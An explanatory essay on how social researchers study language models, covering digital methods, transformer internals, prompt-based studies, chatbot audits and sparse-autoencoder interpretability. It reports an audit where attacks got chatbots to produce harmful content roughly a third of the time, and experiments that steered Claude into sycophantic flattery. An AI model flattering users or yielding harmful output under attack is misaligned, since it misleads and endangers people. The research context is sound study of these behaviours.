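# Studying what foundation models encode, beyond prompting

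## Digital methods, user data and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text comes next. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The finished model can translate, summarize, answer questions and write code. Models this broad are also called foundation models. *Foundation models are platform models* (2024) describes them as very large models that draw on much broader data than earlier systems and suit a wide variety of tasks.

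Sociologists, anthropologists and media scholars now study language models because so many people's writing goes into them. Most of this research uses prompting, in which the researcher asks a model a question and compares its answer with what some group of people would say. A smaller body of work studies what the numbers inside the model encode. To follow it, a reader needs some knowledge of how language models work and of digital methods, a tradition of research on and with the internet.

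### Digital methods and user data

Around 2000, researchers who studied the internet mostly used their existing methods online, such as putting questionnaires on web pages or doing ethnography in forums. In his inaugural lecture, *The end of the virtual* (2009), Richard Rogers, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, called these methods digitized and proposed natively digital methods, which arose with the medium, as an alternative. In *Digitale Methoden*, the German version of the introduction to his textbook *Doing Digital Methods*, Rogers (2021) explains that he uses "native" as programmers do, to describe code written for one particular processor, as opposed to code that runs on it by emulation.

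Data, like methods, can be digitized or natively digital. A scanned book is digitized, while hyperlinks, retweets and likes are natively digital because they never existed on paper. An older method can also be applied to natively digital data, as when webometrics counts hyperlinks the way librarians count citations. Digital methods, in Rogers's sense, take both the data and the method from the medium.

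Rogers calls taking a method from a medium "repurposing". A search engine ranks sources to help people find pages. In July 2007 his group queried Google for "climate change", searched each of the top sites for the names of climate change skeptics, and used the ranking to measure how close the skeptics stood to the top of the issue. Facebook counts likes for its own reasons, but a researcher can use the counts to find out which posts on an anti-Islam page drew the strongest response from its followers. Wikipedia has language versions so that people can read in their own language, and researchers can compare them for evidence about national memory. The Serbian article on Srebrenica has "massacre" in its title, the Bosnian one "genocide" and the Dutch one "fall".

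This tradition came to rely mainly on user data, the traces people leave on digital services, for practical reasons. People post, link and search for their own purposes, so researchers can study this activity without interrupting them with questions. Platforms had already time-stamped, counted and sorted the data. For years, many also provided it through an API, an interface that lets outside programs request data, but a study that depends on an API stops when the company closes it.

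Researchers have disagreed from the start about what such data can prove. When researchers estimated the spread of flu from search queries, they checked the estimates against reports from hospitals and laboratories. The webometrician Mike Thelwall defended this kind of check in general, arguing that web data that correlate with something off the web are at least not random. Rogers asks when web data alone can support a finding. One of his examples is the Dutch journalist Joep Dohmen, who in 2007 compared archived pages of right-wing and extremist websites and found that the language of the right-wing sites had moved closer to that of the extremists over the years. It is debatable whether this shows that Dutch culture hardened or only that Dutch websites did. Anyone who finds a political scale inside a language model must similarly decide whether to check it against voters or against the model's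 own behavior.

Digital methods are especially relevant to language models because the user data they have traditionally studied went into the models. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) point out in *A Sociological Eye on AI* that generative AI can exist only because web users produced and shared so much content. In *Generative AI for Social Research*, Pilati, Munk and Venturini (2024) apply Rogers's distinction between digitized and native methods to chatbots. Giving a chatbot a questionnaire designed for people resembles a digitized method, while a native method would start from what the model itself consists of. The Digital Methods Initiative's *Winter School 2026*, which Rogers directs, asked its participants what "AI native" methods might be. Any answer depends on what a model contains that researchers can work with.

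### One sentence inside a model

We can use the words "The river bank was" as an example input to the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but its successors use the same basic design, the transformer. It is small enough to run in a web browser, where *Transformer Explainer* (2024) lets anyone type a sentence and watch the model process it step by step.

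The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Common English words are one token each, so the example becomes four tokens. The software splits rare words, and many words in other languages, into several tokens. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) connects the splitting of non-English words with models' poorer performance outside English.

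Each token has an embedding, which is a row of 768 numbers in a large table. Training gives similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar surroundings, so one can picture the embeddings as points in a space of 768 dimensions, with related words close together. Such a space is called a latent space. Directions in the space can carry meaning, as well as distances. In a well-known result from an earlier generation of word embeddings, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a point near "queen".

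At this point "bank" has the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The model adds numbers that mark each token's position in the sentence and passes the results through 12 layers, which adjust each token's numbers according to its context. Each layer begins with an operation called attention. It uses the current numbers for "bank" to compute a query, roughly a description of what would be relevant to this token. It also computes a key and a value for every token up to and including "bank". The key describes what information the token can provide, and the value holds the information to pass on. The model multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. Suppose the scores for "The", "river" and "bank" are 1, 3 and 2. A function called softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each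 result by their total, to give shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The result for "bank" is a mixture of the three values in those proportions, with "river" weighted most heavily. GPT-2 runs 12 such calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values.

A second operation, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's numbers separately. The layer adds the results of both operations to the existing numbers instead of replacing them, so information accumulates from layer to layer. By the later layers, the numbers for "bank" in this sentence differ considerably from those in "The savings bank was". The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations. For the four-word example, the main lists alone contain 3,072 activations after each layer and 36,864 across the 12 layers.

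A researcher has to choose which layers and tokens to examine. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) explains in its primer for humanities scholars that early layers mostly encode word forms and syntax, while deeper ones encode more abstract and context-dependent meaning. A GPT-type model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. In "The bank of the river", the numbers for "bank" therefore can't reflect "river", and only the numbers for "river" or later tokens can combine the two.

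The prediction comes from the last token, "was". *VISIT* (2023) describes the final step, in which the model rescales that token's numbers from the top layer and multiplies them by a decoding matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. "Covered" should get a fairly high probability and "democracy" almost none. The software then draws a token, appends it to the sentence and repeats the procedure. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, unless the user sets the software to always take the most probable token.

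The weights are the parts of the model that stay the same from one sentence to the next: the embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the feed-forward networks, and the decoding matrix. Training fixes them, and they determine how the model processes any text. Activations exist only while the model is processing a text.

| Part of the process | In the example | What a researcher could observe there |
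|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Four entries from the vocabulary | How many pieces the same content takes in different languages |
| Weights | The embedding table and the matrices in each layer | Which words lie close together; how two versions of a model differ |
| Activations | 768 numbers per token after each layer | Whether texts that differ in topic, dialect or viewpoint land in different regions |
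| Next-token probabilities | A share for each of 50,257 tokens | How likely each continuation is, including those that hardly ever appear |
| Generated text | "covered", or another draw | What a user would read |

Prompting studies mostly work in the last row, and sometimes in the one above it.

### Pre-training and post-training

The weights get their values in two phases. In pre-training, the developers run text through the network, compare its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 2.5 if that probability was 8%, and 0.7 if it was 50%. No one has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token, so pre-training can use trillions of tokens. Most of these tokens come from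 the web. Barolo reports that material from the web archive Common Crawl makes up 85.3% of Dolma, a public training collection of three trillion tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. For InstructGPT, an early case, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these. Annotators then compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network to predict the annotators' preferences and adjust the language model to score well with that network. Developers have also used upvotes on Reddit comments as preference data, so a natively digital object of the kind Rogers collects can help shape how a model responds.

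This second phase is a serious complication for cultural research. Barolo lists its side effects as including a tendency to agree with the user and a stronger liberal lean, which reflects the annotators' own preferences. Neuman and Coleman (2026) want to use models as instruments for studying human behavior. In *The Third Ambition*, they call this phase a "normative control layer" and warn that it can obscure the cultural regularities that a model learned in pre-training. A chatbot's answer to a survey question therefore has at least two sources, the web's text and the company's idea of a good assistant, and a researcher cannot separate them using the answer alone. Looking inside the model does not remove the problem, because post-training changes the weights and therefore the activations. But where a developer has published both the base model and the assistant, a researcher can run the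 same sentence through each and compare.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this outsiders can do depends on what the company releases. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders send in text and get text back, sometimes with probabilities. The weights stay on the company's servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 or DeepSeek R1. Researchers can then run the model on their own machines, record every activation and even alter activations while it runs. The company also cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, which matters to scholars who have lost data when a platform's API disappeared.

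The developers of most open-weight models do not release their training texts, however, so a researcher may find a pattern in the activations and have no way to trace it to anything that people wrote. A few fully open models do come with their training data. The nonprofit institute AI2, which also built Dolma, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights.

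Open-weight models made up over half of the models commercially available in spring 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that they trail the best closed models by less than a year. Scholars who need access to a model's internals therefore give up some capability, but they do not have to study obsolete models.

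### What a model encodes, and whether to call it knowledge

"Internal knowledge space" is a convenient name for everything that a model's weights and activations encode, as distinct from the text it produces. The word "knowledge" is doubtful, and Barolo puts it in quotation marks, arguing that a model maps the statistics of language without understanding it, and produces text by sampling from probabilities instead of looking facts up.

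Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, note that the technical literature has no settled definition of knowledge either, and they propose one that can be computed. For a factual question, such as who wrote a certain book, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct phrasings and five wrong names make ten pairs, and a model that ranks eight of them properly has a knowledge of 0.8. The result depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal score may use activations, which Gekhman and colleagues read with a simple classifier they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

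They tested this on about 1,700 questions with three open-weight models, drawing 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score detected more knowledge than any external one in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in the 1,000 attempts, so someone who read only the answers would not have seen that fact.

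This is the best short argument for looking inside a model, but it has a weakness. The classifier was trained on some 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no such training. The test questions were not among those 2,000, so the classifier cannot have memorized their answers, and the information must have been present in the activations in some form. This does not show whether the model itself uses that information. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, and a critic could fairly reply that what they measured belongs to the model and the classifier together. Culture is harder still to study this way, because a ranking of possible authors for a book can be checked against the real one, but there is no answer key for how close two nations' values are or where the political center lies.

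Neuman and Coleman would object at a more basic level. They separate the model from its output, as anyone studying the inside must, but they hold that the model "cannot be directly observed" and that researchers have access only to what it generates. They are right if "the model" means the full set of probabilities for every possible text, since nobody could run every text. They are also right in practice about closed models. But researchers can read an open model's weights from a file and record its activations. They then have to infer what those numbers stand for, and the inference may be wrong.

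Looking inside a model might show researchers things that its answers do not, most obviously about the people who wrote its training text. Neuman and Coleman describe these people as a lopsided sample that overrepresents Western, English-speaking and well-connected writers, and that developers' filters skew further by removing some varieties of language more than others. A pattern might also come from the annotators and staff who shaped the assistant, or from the model itself. Pilati and colleagues give an example of the last from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, where the weddings in the training images are more diverse than the weddings in the images it generates. Anyone who used the generated images to study the people in the training data would have underestimated how much those people differ.

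## Exploring a model from outside with prompts

A researcher who works only with prompts can change a prompt in small steps, collect many outputs for each version and compare them. An ethnographer similarly learns how people see the world without examining their brains. Anders Kristian Munk, an anthropologist of technology, made this comparison in Anthropology News in 2023, calling deep neural networks "as unexplainable as any human informant".

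### Synthetic probes

In *Synthetic Probes* (2024), Gabriele de Seta, a sociologist at the University of Bergen, asks how a Chinese video model depicts China. Alibaba released the model, ModelScopeT2V, in March 2023. It turns a short English description into a clip of up to four seconds. The model starts from random noise in a latent space, removes the noise step by step, guided by the text, and converts the result into pixels. De Seta used a free version on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where he could type a prompt and change a few settings.

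More than half of the clips for the prompt "China" were undulating blobs or stripes, and the others ranged from blurry city sights to formless maps. He then added nouns. "Chinese architecture" worked well, while "Chinese internet cafe" and "future China" produced mostly noise. Small changes in wording made a large difference. "Chinese man" gave long shots of featureless figures on gray pavements, while "man, China" gave colorful close-ups of clearly Asian men. He generated clips for each prompt, at first five or six and later as many as thirty, until new ones seemed to add nothing. He then tried a neighboring prompt, moving for instance from "Chinese city" to "Chinese metropolis". After six months he had used over 80 prompts and generated more than 1,000 clips, which he edited into a documentary, *Latent China*.

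De Seta calls a prompt designed in this way a synthetic probe. It has to be narrow enough to produce something recognizable, but broad enough that the content comes from the model rather than the request. Guides to prompting usually recommend describing the desired image in detail instead. The name comes partly from the "cultural probes" of the 1990s, packages of materials that designers gave people to draw out impressions of their lives. Computer scientists use "probe" to mean a small classifier that reads a network's activations, which de Seta's probes don't access.

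His firmest finding is about the training data. Every clip has a smudged imitation of the watermark of Shutterstock, a stock footage company. Alibaba's researchers had trained the model on WebVid, a collection of ten million captioned Shutterstock previews, and it had learned the watermark as a normal part of any video. An outsider could have guessed the source from the clips alone.

De Seta also found patterns in how the model represents China. It shows landscapes and cities from the air. Shanghai appears as skyscrapers at night, and Kashgar as beige, sandy streets. The names of ethnic minorities produce stereotyped costumes, and "Chinese family" always produces a nuclear family. "Mao Zedong" produces what looks like black-and-white film or grainy television, so the model associates a historical figure with the recording technology of his time.

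The source of these patterns is harder to identify. Stock footage of China may contain many aerial shots, or the model may exaggerate a modest preference in the data, just as Stable Diffusion narrows the range of weddings it depicts. Generating more clips would not be enough to tell which, but someone could find out by counting the aerial shots among WebVid clips with similar captions. De Seta leaves a similar question open about the prompt "Chinese internet cafe", which may have failed because it was too specific or because the training data had too few examples.

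His rule for when to stop also has a limit, because thirty clips are enough to learn what a model usually produces but can easily miss rarer outputs. If the model produces a certain kind of scene in 2% of its clips for some prompt, the chance that none of the thirty clips contains it is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%.

De Seta would probably accept this, since he calls his probes imprecise and warns against treating them as an objective method. His more basic reason for studying models from outside is that a latent space has far too many dimensions for anyone to perceive, and each output is a minuscule slice of it. He argues that even someone who could see the exact weights behind an output could not work out what the model had generalized from its training data or how this contributed to the result. Researchers can therefore know a latent space only indirectly, by relating inputs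 to outputs.

De Seta is right that nobody can read meaning directly off a list of weights, but hardly anyone proposes doing so. His argument doesn't rule out indirect evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as that from the classifier Gekhman and colleagues trained on activations. Alibaba had also made ModelScopeT2V available for download, so he could have examined its internals. He chose to stay outside in order to study the model as ordinary users encounter it.

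### From latent space ethnography to synthetic ethnography

The idea of doing fieldwork in a latent space is a little older. In the conference paper *Latent space ethnography*, Pohjonen, de Seta and Knuutila (2022) complained that anthropologists had studied AI systems only "from the outside", as objects of inquiry, for example in critiques of predictive policing and facial recognition. They proposed using generative models as research tools as well. In their case studies, they asked models to picture key historical events and examined how the models reconstructed them. They used "outside" in a different sense from this section. They wanted researchers to work with the models, but this still mostly meant working with the models' output.

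Two years later, the same three scholars had broadened the idea and renamed it. In *Synthetic ethnography*, a summary of their 2024 article, De Seta, Pohjonen and Knuutila (2025) combine Rogers's idea of repurposing digital media with "field devices", a term from experimental ethnography for inventive techniques that anchor fieldwork. Each author contributed a case. One studied deepfakes by making synthetic media himself, and another explored how the training data of text-to-image models represent ethnicity. The third contributed a tool for "latent walks", in which a researcher typically moves through a latent space in small steps and looks at the output along the way. Only the walks take place in latent space, which had become one of several field sites, alongside user communities and collections of training images.

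This broader program is better suited to explaining what a model produces, because it adds evidence that can't be obtained from outputs. Sahana Udupa's "prompt ethnography" (2026), described on the Center for Digital Dignity's *AI is listening* page, likewise draws on both exchanges with models and public controversies about their behavior. Udupa wants to infer why models generate the responses they do on politically charged topics, and it is rarely possible to determine causes from a transcript alone.

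### One question in 32 wordings

Mathieu Jacomy and Erik Borra varied their prompts systematically, whereas De Seta had done so by feel. In an essay for Pilati, Munk and Venturini's *Repurposing Generative AI for Social Research* (2024), they asked language models for people's dates of birth and measured how often rewording the question changed the answer.

They chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon, with 16 men and 16 women from each. Their basic prompt was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the exact date in a fixed format. They defined five small changes to it, such as replacing "date" with "day" or dropping the capital letter at the start. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 wordings with the same meaning. They sent all 32 wordings for each person to seven models in nine set-ups, a total of 36,864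 requests, and set randomness as low as each model allowed.

Jacomy and Borra scored self-consistency as the probability that two answers picked at random from the 32 are the same. This is the sum of the squared shares of each distinct answer. If 24 wordings produce one date and 8 produce another, the score is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A model that always gives the same date scores 100%.

GPT-4, queried in July 2023, did best, with an average of 70.5%. Models were more consistent about famous people. Across all the models, self-consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views. GPT-4's dates were correct 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time for people on whom all 32 answers agreed, so consistency was a useful sign of correctness in GPT-4. It was almost worthless in Falcon-7B, a weaker model, which gave perfectly consistent dates for 20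 people and was right about one.

These models are far out of date, and the percentages are no guide to current ones. The design is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a chatbot without access to the weights. Jacomy and Borra suggest doing so in the classroom. In 2024, they asked ChatGPT when Jon Micah Sumrall was born, and it gave various dates from 1977 to 1980. Wikipedia lists the singer's birth date as October 13, 1980. They had to open a new chat each time, since a model tends to repeat an earlier answer in the same chat. When they asked whether it knew the date with certainty, ChatGPT sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. Most often, its answer suggested that it did not know but gave a date anyway.

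Jacomy and Borra start from the traditional account of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. They count any statement a language model asserts as a belief, and perfect self-consistency as a justification, because it makes a lucky guess unlikely. GPT-4 gave Steve Jobs's birth date correctly in all 32 cases, so by this standard it knew the date. However, it did not know that it knew the date, because a model's statements about its own knowledge are outputs too and can be just as inconsistent.

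The standard is too lenient in Falcon's case. Falcon gave 20 consistent dates, only one of them correct, and the standard would count that one as knowledge, though it looks very much like luck. Jacomy and Borra acknowledge that stricter procedures would narrow the cases in which a model can be said to know something. One obvious addition is the model's record on similar questions, which is easy to check for birth dates. A researcher who asks about values or national character has no such record to check, so perfect agreement among 32 answers could reflect either something the model learned from many writers or a stock reply.

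### Programming on someone else's platform

Wording matters so much partly because a prompt is an instruction as well as a question. In *Foundation models are platform models*, Burkhardt and Rieder describe prompting as an algorithmic technique that makes a foundation model programmable, so different audiences can use the same model as a platform for their own purposes. They argue that foundation models and prompting strengthen the dominance of the largest technology companies, partly through centralization and lock-in.

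Software developers already treat prompts as programs. One example in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) is a feature of a video-meeting service that takes a transcript and a participant's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. The developer writes the program in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous and less precise than code. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026) does not fully equate prompting with programming, and places the prompt uneasily between code and natural expression. Jacomy and Borra's results fit this intermediate position, since a human reader would take their 32 sentences as the same question, but the model often returns different results for them.

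When researchers study a hosted chatbot, the platform matters as much as the model, because the company decides which settings users can change and what else the model receives along with their prompts. Scholars of digital methods met the same problem on older platforms, but they could visit and read the pages that a search engine ranked. They often have no such documents to compare a chatbot's answer with.

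### What an output leaves undecided

The wording of a question may cause a chatbot to give a surprising answer about religion or politics. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests of two Google models from 2022, PaLM and LaMDA. Johnson asked PaLM a question from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs, in several forms. These asked how important religion was in the respondent's life, how unimportant it was, or used both words in either order. She did something similar with LaMDA for family, and small changes between "important", "not important" and "unimportant" produced divergent answers. Johnson's benchmark therefore averages over sets of paraphrases, which proved more reliable than single prompts.

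She also draws a stronger conclusion, that a model has no fixed answer and every prompt helps to create the one it gives. If so, researchers should report the range of answers across many wordings rather than look for one true opinion. This is a serious objection to treating a chatbot as a survey respondent. It also applies to some research on models' internals, because activations depend on the input text just as answers do.

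Answers also vary because the model samples tokens at random. Suppose a chatbot would call religion "very important" in 70% of fresh chats. A researcher who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a different answer. If she asks 100 times, the standard error of her estimate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. More repetitions reduce this error, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. De Seta could fix the random seed to get the same clip again, but consumer chatbots seldom let users do this.

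Post-training makes a model's answers harder to interpret, even when they are stable. A chatbot that declines to rank religions may have learned from its training text that people find such rankings offensive, or annotators may have rewarded it for declining. Either would produce the same refusal. Comparing the chatbot with its base model could help separate the two explanations, but the makers of the most widely used chatbots generally do not release their base models.

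Other components often sit between the user and the model. *Caught in the Cascade* calls them "middle layers" and lists system prompts (instructions that an operator places before the user's text), memory functions, knowledge bases and safety guardrails. They can change a system's behavior in ways that tests of the bare model or of the finished application do not detect. Jacomy and Borra ran into this problem when they tried their experiment on Google's Gemini. Gemini did better than ChatGPT, and its answers even included the fact that sources disagreed about a birth date, but they noted that Gemini was a whole system, with the language model only one part of it. Its better answers were therefore not clear evidence of a better model.

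Finally, a company can change any of these components without telling anyone. Jacomy and Borra tested one version of GPT-3 on two dates with the same settings and treated the runs as separate models, which is a sensible precaution with a hosted model. If a finding disappears after six months, the first result may have been chance, or the company may have altered the weights, the system prompt or a filter. The researcher can at least record the date and the full prompt, repeat her questions on a schedule and run the same test on a downloaded model whose weights stay fixed. A sudden shift in only the chatbot's answers would then suggest that the company had changed something, but wouldn't show which component.

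### Auditing the chatbots people use

Much of this uncertainty matters less to someone who wants to know what chatbots tell the public. People see outputs that include the effects of hidden instructions and filters, which a study of an open model's activations would leave out. For closed models, outputs are also all that most researchers can observe, though companies give a few special access.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put the same harmful request to four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Online Harms AI Audit*. Claude turned the request down however it was worded, while Gemini gave harmful answers. ChatGPT's results lay between those two, and Meta's chatbot cut off the exchange at the outset. In longer conversations about the harms that Canada's online safety law covers, roughly one attack in three got a chatbot to produce or help produce harmful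 content. A regulator can act on that result without knowing how any of the models represents the topic.

Other auditors vary the language. A project described by Loyola University Chicago tested chatbots on conspiracy theories in nine languages, from English and Chinese to Irish, and found a significant difference between languages with much training material and those with little. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) designed an audit that compares how election content is moderated across languages, chatbots and interfaces. Comparing interfaces can narrow down the cause of a refusal. If a company's app refuses a question that the same model answers through the API, the refusal probably comes from something the company added to the app. If both refuse, it may come from the model's weights or from a filter that the app and the API share.

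The Digital Methods Initiative in Amsterdam included this kind of investigation, under the name "guardrail auditing", in its Winter School in January 2026. The organizers asked how researchers can detect the limits that companies put on chatbots to avoid giving offense, and how these limits affect the quality of research data. They also asked when researchers should check a chatbot's findings by hand or against other chatbots. Researchers in Rogers's tradition know this concern from working with Google's rankings, where they also had to ask how much came from society and how much from Google.

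Firdaus's *Report from the Winter School for Digital Methods* describes a project that audited chatbots as research assistants. A team of 20 used models such as Gemini to analyze 1,000 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer based on Claude, following grounded theory, a method that builds concepts up from the material. Half of the team left the analysis to the models, and the other half supervised and intervened. The machine-led analyses favored general stories over close interpretation. Human supervision did not fully solve this, because the supervisors often ended up writing prompts and managing output instead of interpreting the interviews. A scholar who uses one chatbot to summarize the outputs of another could therefore lose the odd details that made de Seta's clips informative.

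Guardrail audits work best when a chatbot gives some answer to compare. When Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation, Steel and colleagues could record the block as a fact about the product, but a scholar studying what Meta's model had learned about the subject would have had no output to interpret.

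## The proposal to study models on their own terms

In October 2024, the journal *Sociologica* published the studies by de Seta and by Jacomy and Borra in a symposium, which Pilati and colleagues introduced. Their introduction separates research that compares a model with known human groups from research that describes what the model has learned without using any human group as a template. They associate the template-free approach with natively digital methods and recommend it. Yet all six articles in the symposium work with prompts, outputs or the place of AI in a research workflow. The editors took their example of the template-free approach from Anthropic, whose researchers had changed numbers inside one of the company's own models and found that its answers changed.

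### Models as compressed culture

Studies that compare models with human groups often start from a questionnaire. One team gave ChatGPT the World Values Survey and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Northern Europe. Another found that Chinese models such as Baidu's Ernie Bot did better than Western ones on questions about traditional Chinese medicine. Pilati and colleagues trace such studies to the assumption that a language model compresses culture. On this view, the weights hold a smaller, approximate copy of patterns that already existed in some population, and the researcher has to find out which population it was.

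Such a comparison helps anyone deciding whether a chatbot suits its users, but it always finds a nearest group, even when the model resembles none of them. Suppose a survey has two questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Country A averages 8 and 4, and country B averages 3 and 8. A chatbot that answers 9 and 9 is 5.1 points from A and 6.1 from B, so a researcher would report that it resembles A, although neither country gives high answers to both questions. Pilati and colleagues add that a model can depart from its own training data, as Stable Diffusion did with weddings, so its weights may not contain a copy of any group.

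### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher who starts from the model needs a unit to describe. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number that a feed-forward network computes on the way to its result. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model Anthropic released that March. A typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts, so no single label fitted it.

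The usual explanation is superposition, which builds on the hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction in latent space. A model with 768 numbers per token has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in that space meet at an angle between 86 and 94 degrees about 95% of the time. A network can therefore use many more directions than it has dimensions, although activating one concept then slightly activates others. This interference is small as long as few concepts are active at once, and a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge rarely concerns immunology as well. However, each neuron takes part in representing many concepts, so a researcher can learn little about any one of them from a single neuron.

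Templeton and colleagues were fairly convinced that this theory was useful, but acknowledged that researchers had not tested it much.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list, called a dictionary. Anthropic's team applied one halfway through Claude, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Its input was the residual stream, which is each token's main list of activations.

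Call the activations for one token *x*. The autoencoder first computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature *i*, as long as *x* itself. The autoencoder multiplies the two lists as attention multiplies a query by a key, and adds a learned constant, bᵢ. ReLU leaves positive results unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the active features:

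x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each feature has a learned direction dᵢ in Claude's latent space, and *c* is a learned list of constants. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The sum penalizes each active feature in proportion to both its activity and the length of its direction. If the penalty ignored length, training could make it almost disappear by combining tiny activities with very long directions. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

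The penalty on activity favors using few active features. Suppose *x* consists of the numbers 3 and 4, *c* is zero and λ is 1. Two features that point along the axes can rebuild *x* exactly with activities of 3 and 4, for a loss of 7. One feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with an activity of 5, for a loss of 5. If this combination is common in the data, training will tend to give it a feature of its own. But the penalty also favors activities that are too low. Lowering the activity from 5 to 4.5 leaves an error of 0.5, which adds only 0.25 when squared, so the loss falls to 4.75. Sparse autoencoders of this type therefore systematically understate how active their features are, a flaw known as shrinkage.

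Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on text similar to part of Claude's pre-training data. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the largest dictionary's features never became active, leaving about 12 million working features.

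Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

### How features get their labels

A trained feature comes with only a number, so researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is most active. For feature 34M/31164353, nearly all of these texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It was active on photographs of the bridge too, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

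Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so the team had Claude models describe many of them. To check a label, they had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score it against about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). For four features that the team chose as straightforward, the label fitted well where the feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. The bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

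These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This difficulty matters for feature 1M/847723, which they labeled "sycophantic praise". Several of its top examples are lines of dialogue that flatter a ruler or master, including a toast to the emperor Nero. From these examples alone, a reader might suspect that the feature represents how subjects talk to tyrants in films.

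### Steering a model toward flattery

The team tested such labels by steering, or changing activations while the model runs. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked what Claude thought of it. Claude normally replied that the saying was an old idiom. When the researchers held the praise feature at five times the highest activity they had seen in text, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. The conversation doesn't involve a ruler, so the result supports the broader label.

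Holding a feature at a fixed value is called clamping. The researchers split Claude's activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, which is whatever the dictionary misses. They set the feature's activity in the reconstruction to a chosen value *k*, put the error back unchanged and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did this at every token. In the notation above, the new activations are:

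x′ = x + (k − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Another form of steering adds a direction without asking how active it already is:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the direction and α for the strength. The direction can come from a dictionary, or a researcher can compute it by subtracting the average activations for neutral texts from the average for flattering texts.

The two procedures give different results when a feature is already active. Suppose *k* and α are both 40 and *v* is the feature's direction. If the feature is off, clamping and adding both bring it to 40. If it is already at 6, clamping still brings it to 40, while adding brings it to 46. Clamping to zero removes a feature wherever it occurs, which adding a constant cannot do.

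Templeton and colleagues compared clamped features with directions computed from just one or two pairs of examples. The two methods worked about equally well in two of seven cases, but in the other five, including sycophancy, only clamping produced the expected behavior. The researchers had picked cases where clamping was already known to work, and they noted that directions based on more examples might do as well or better. Anthropic later produced excessive flattery by adding a sycophancy direction to small open-weight models, The Decoder reported.

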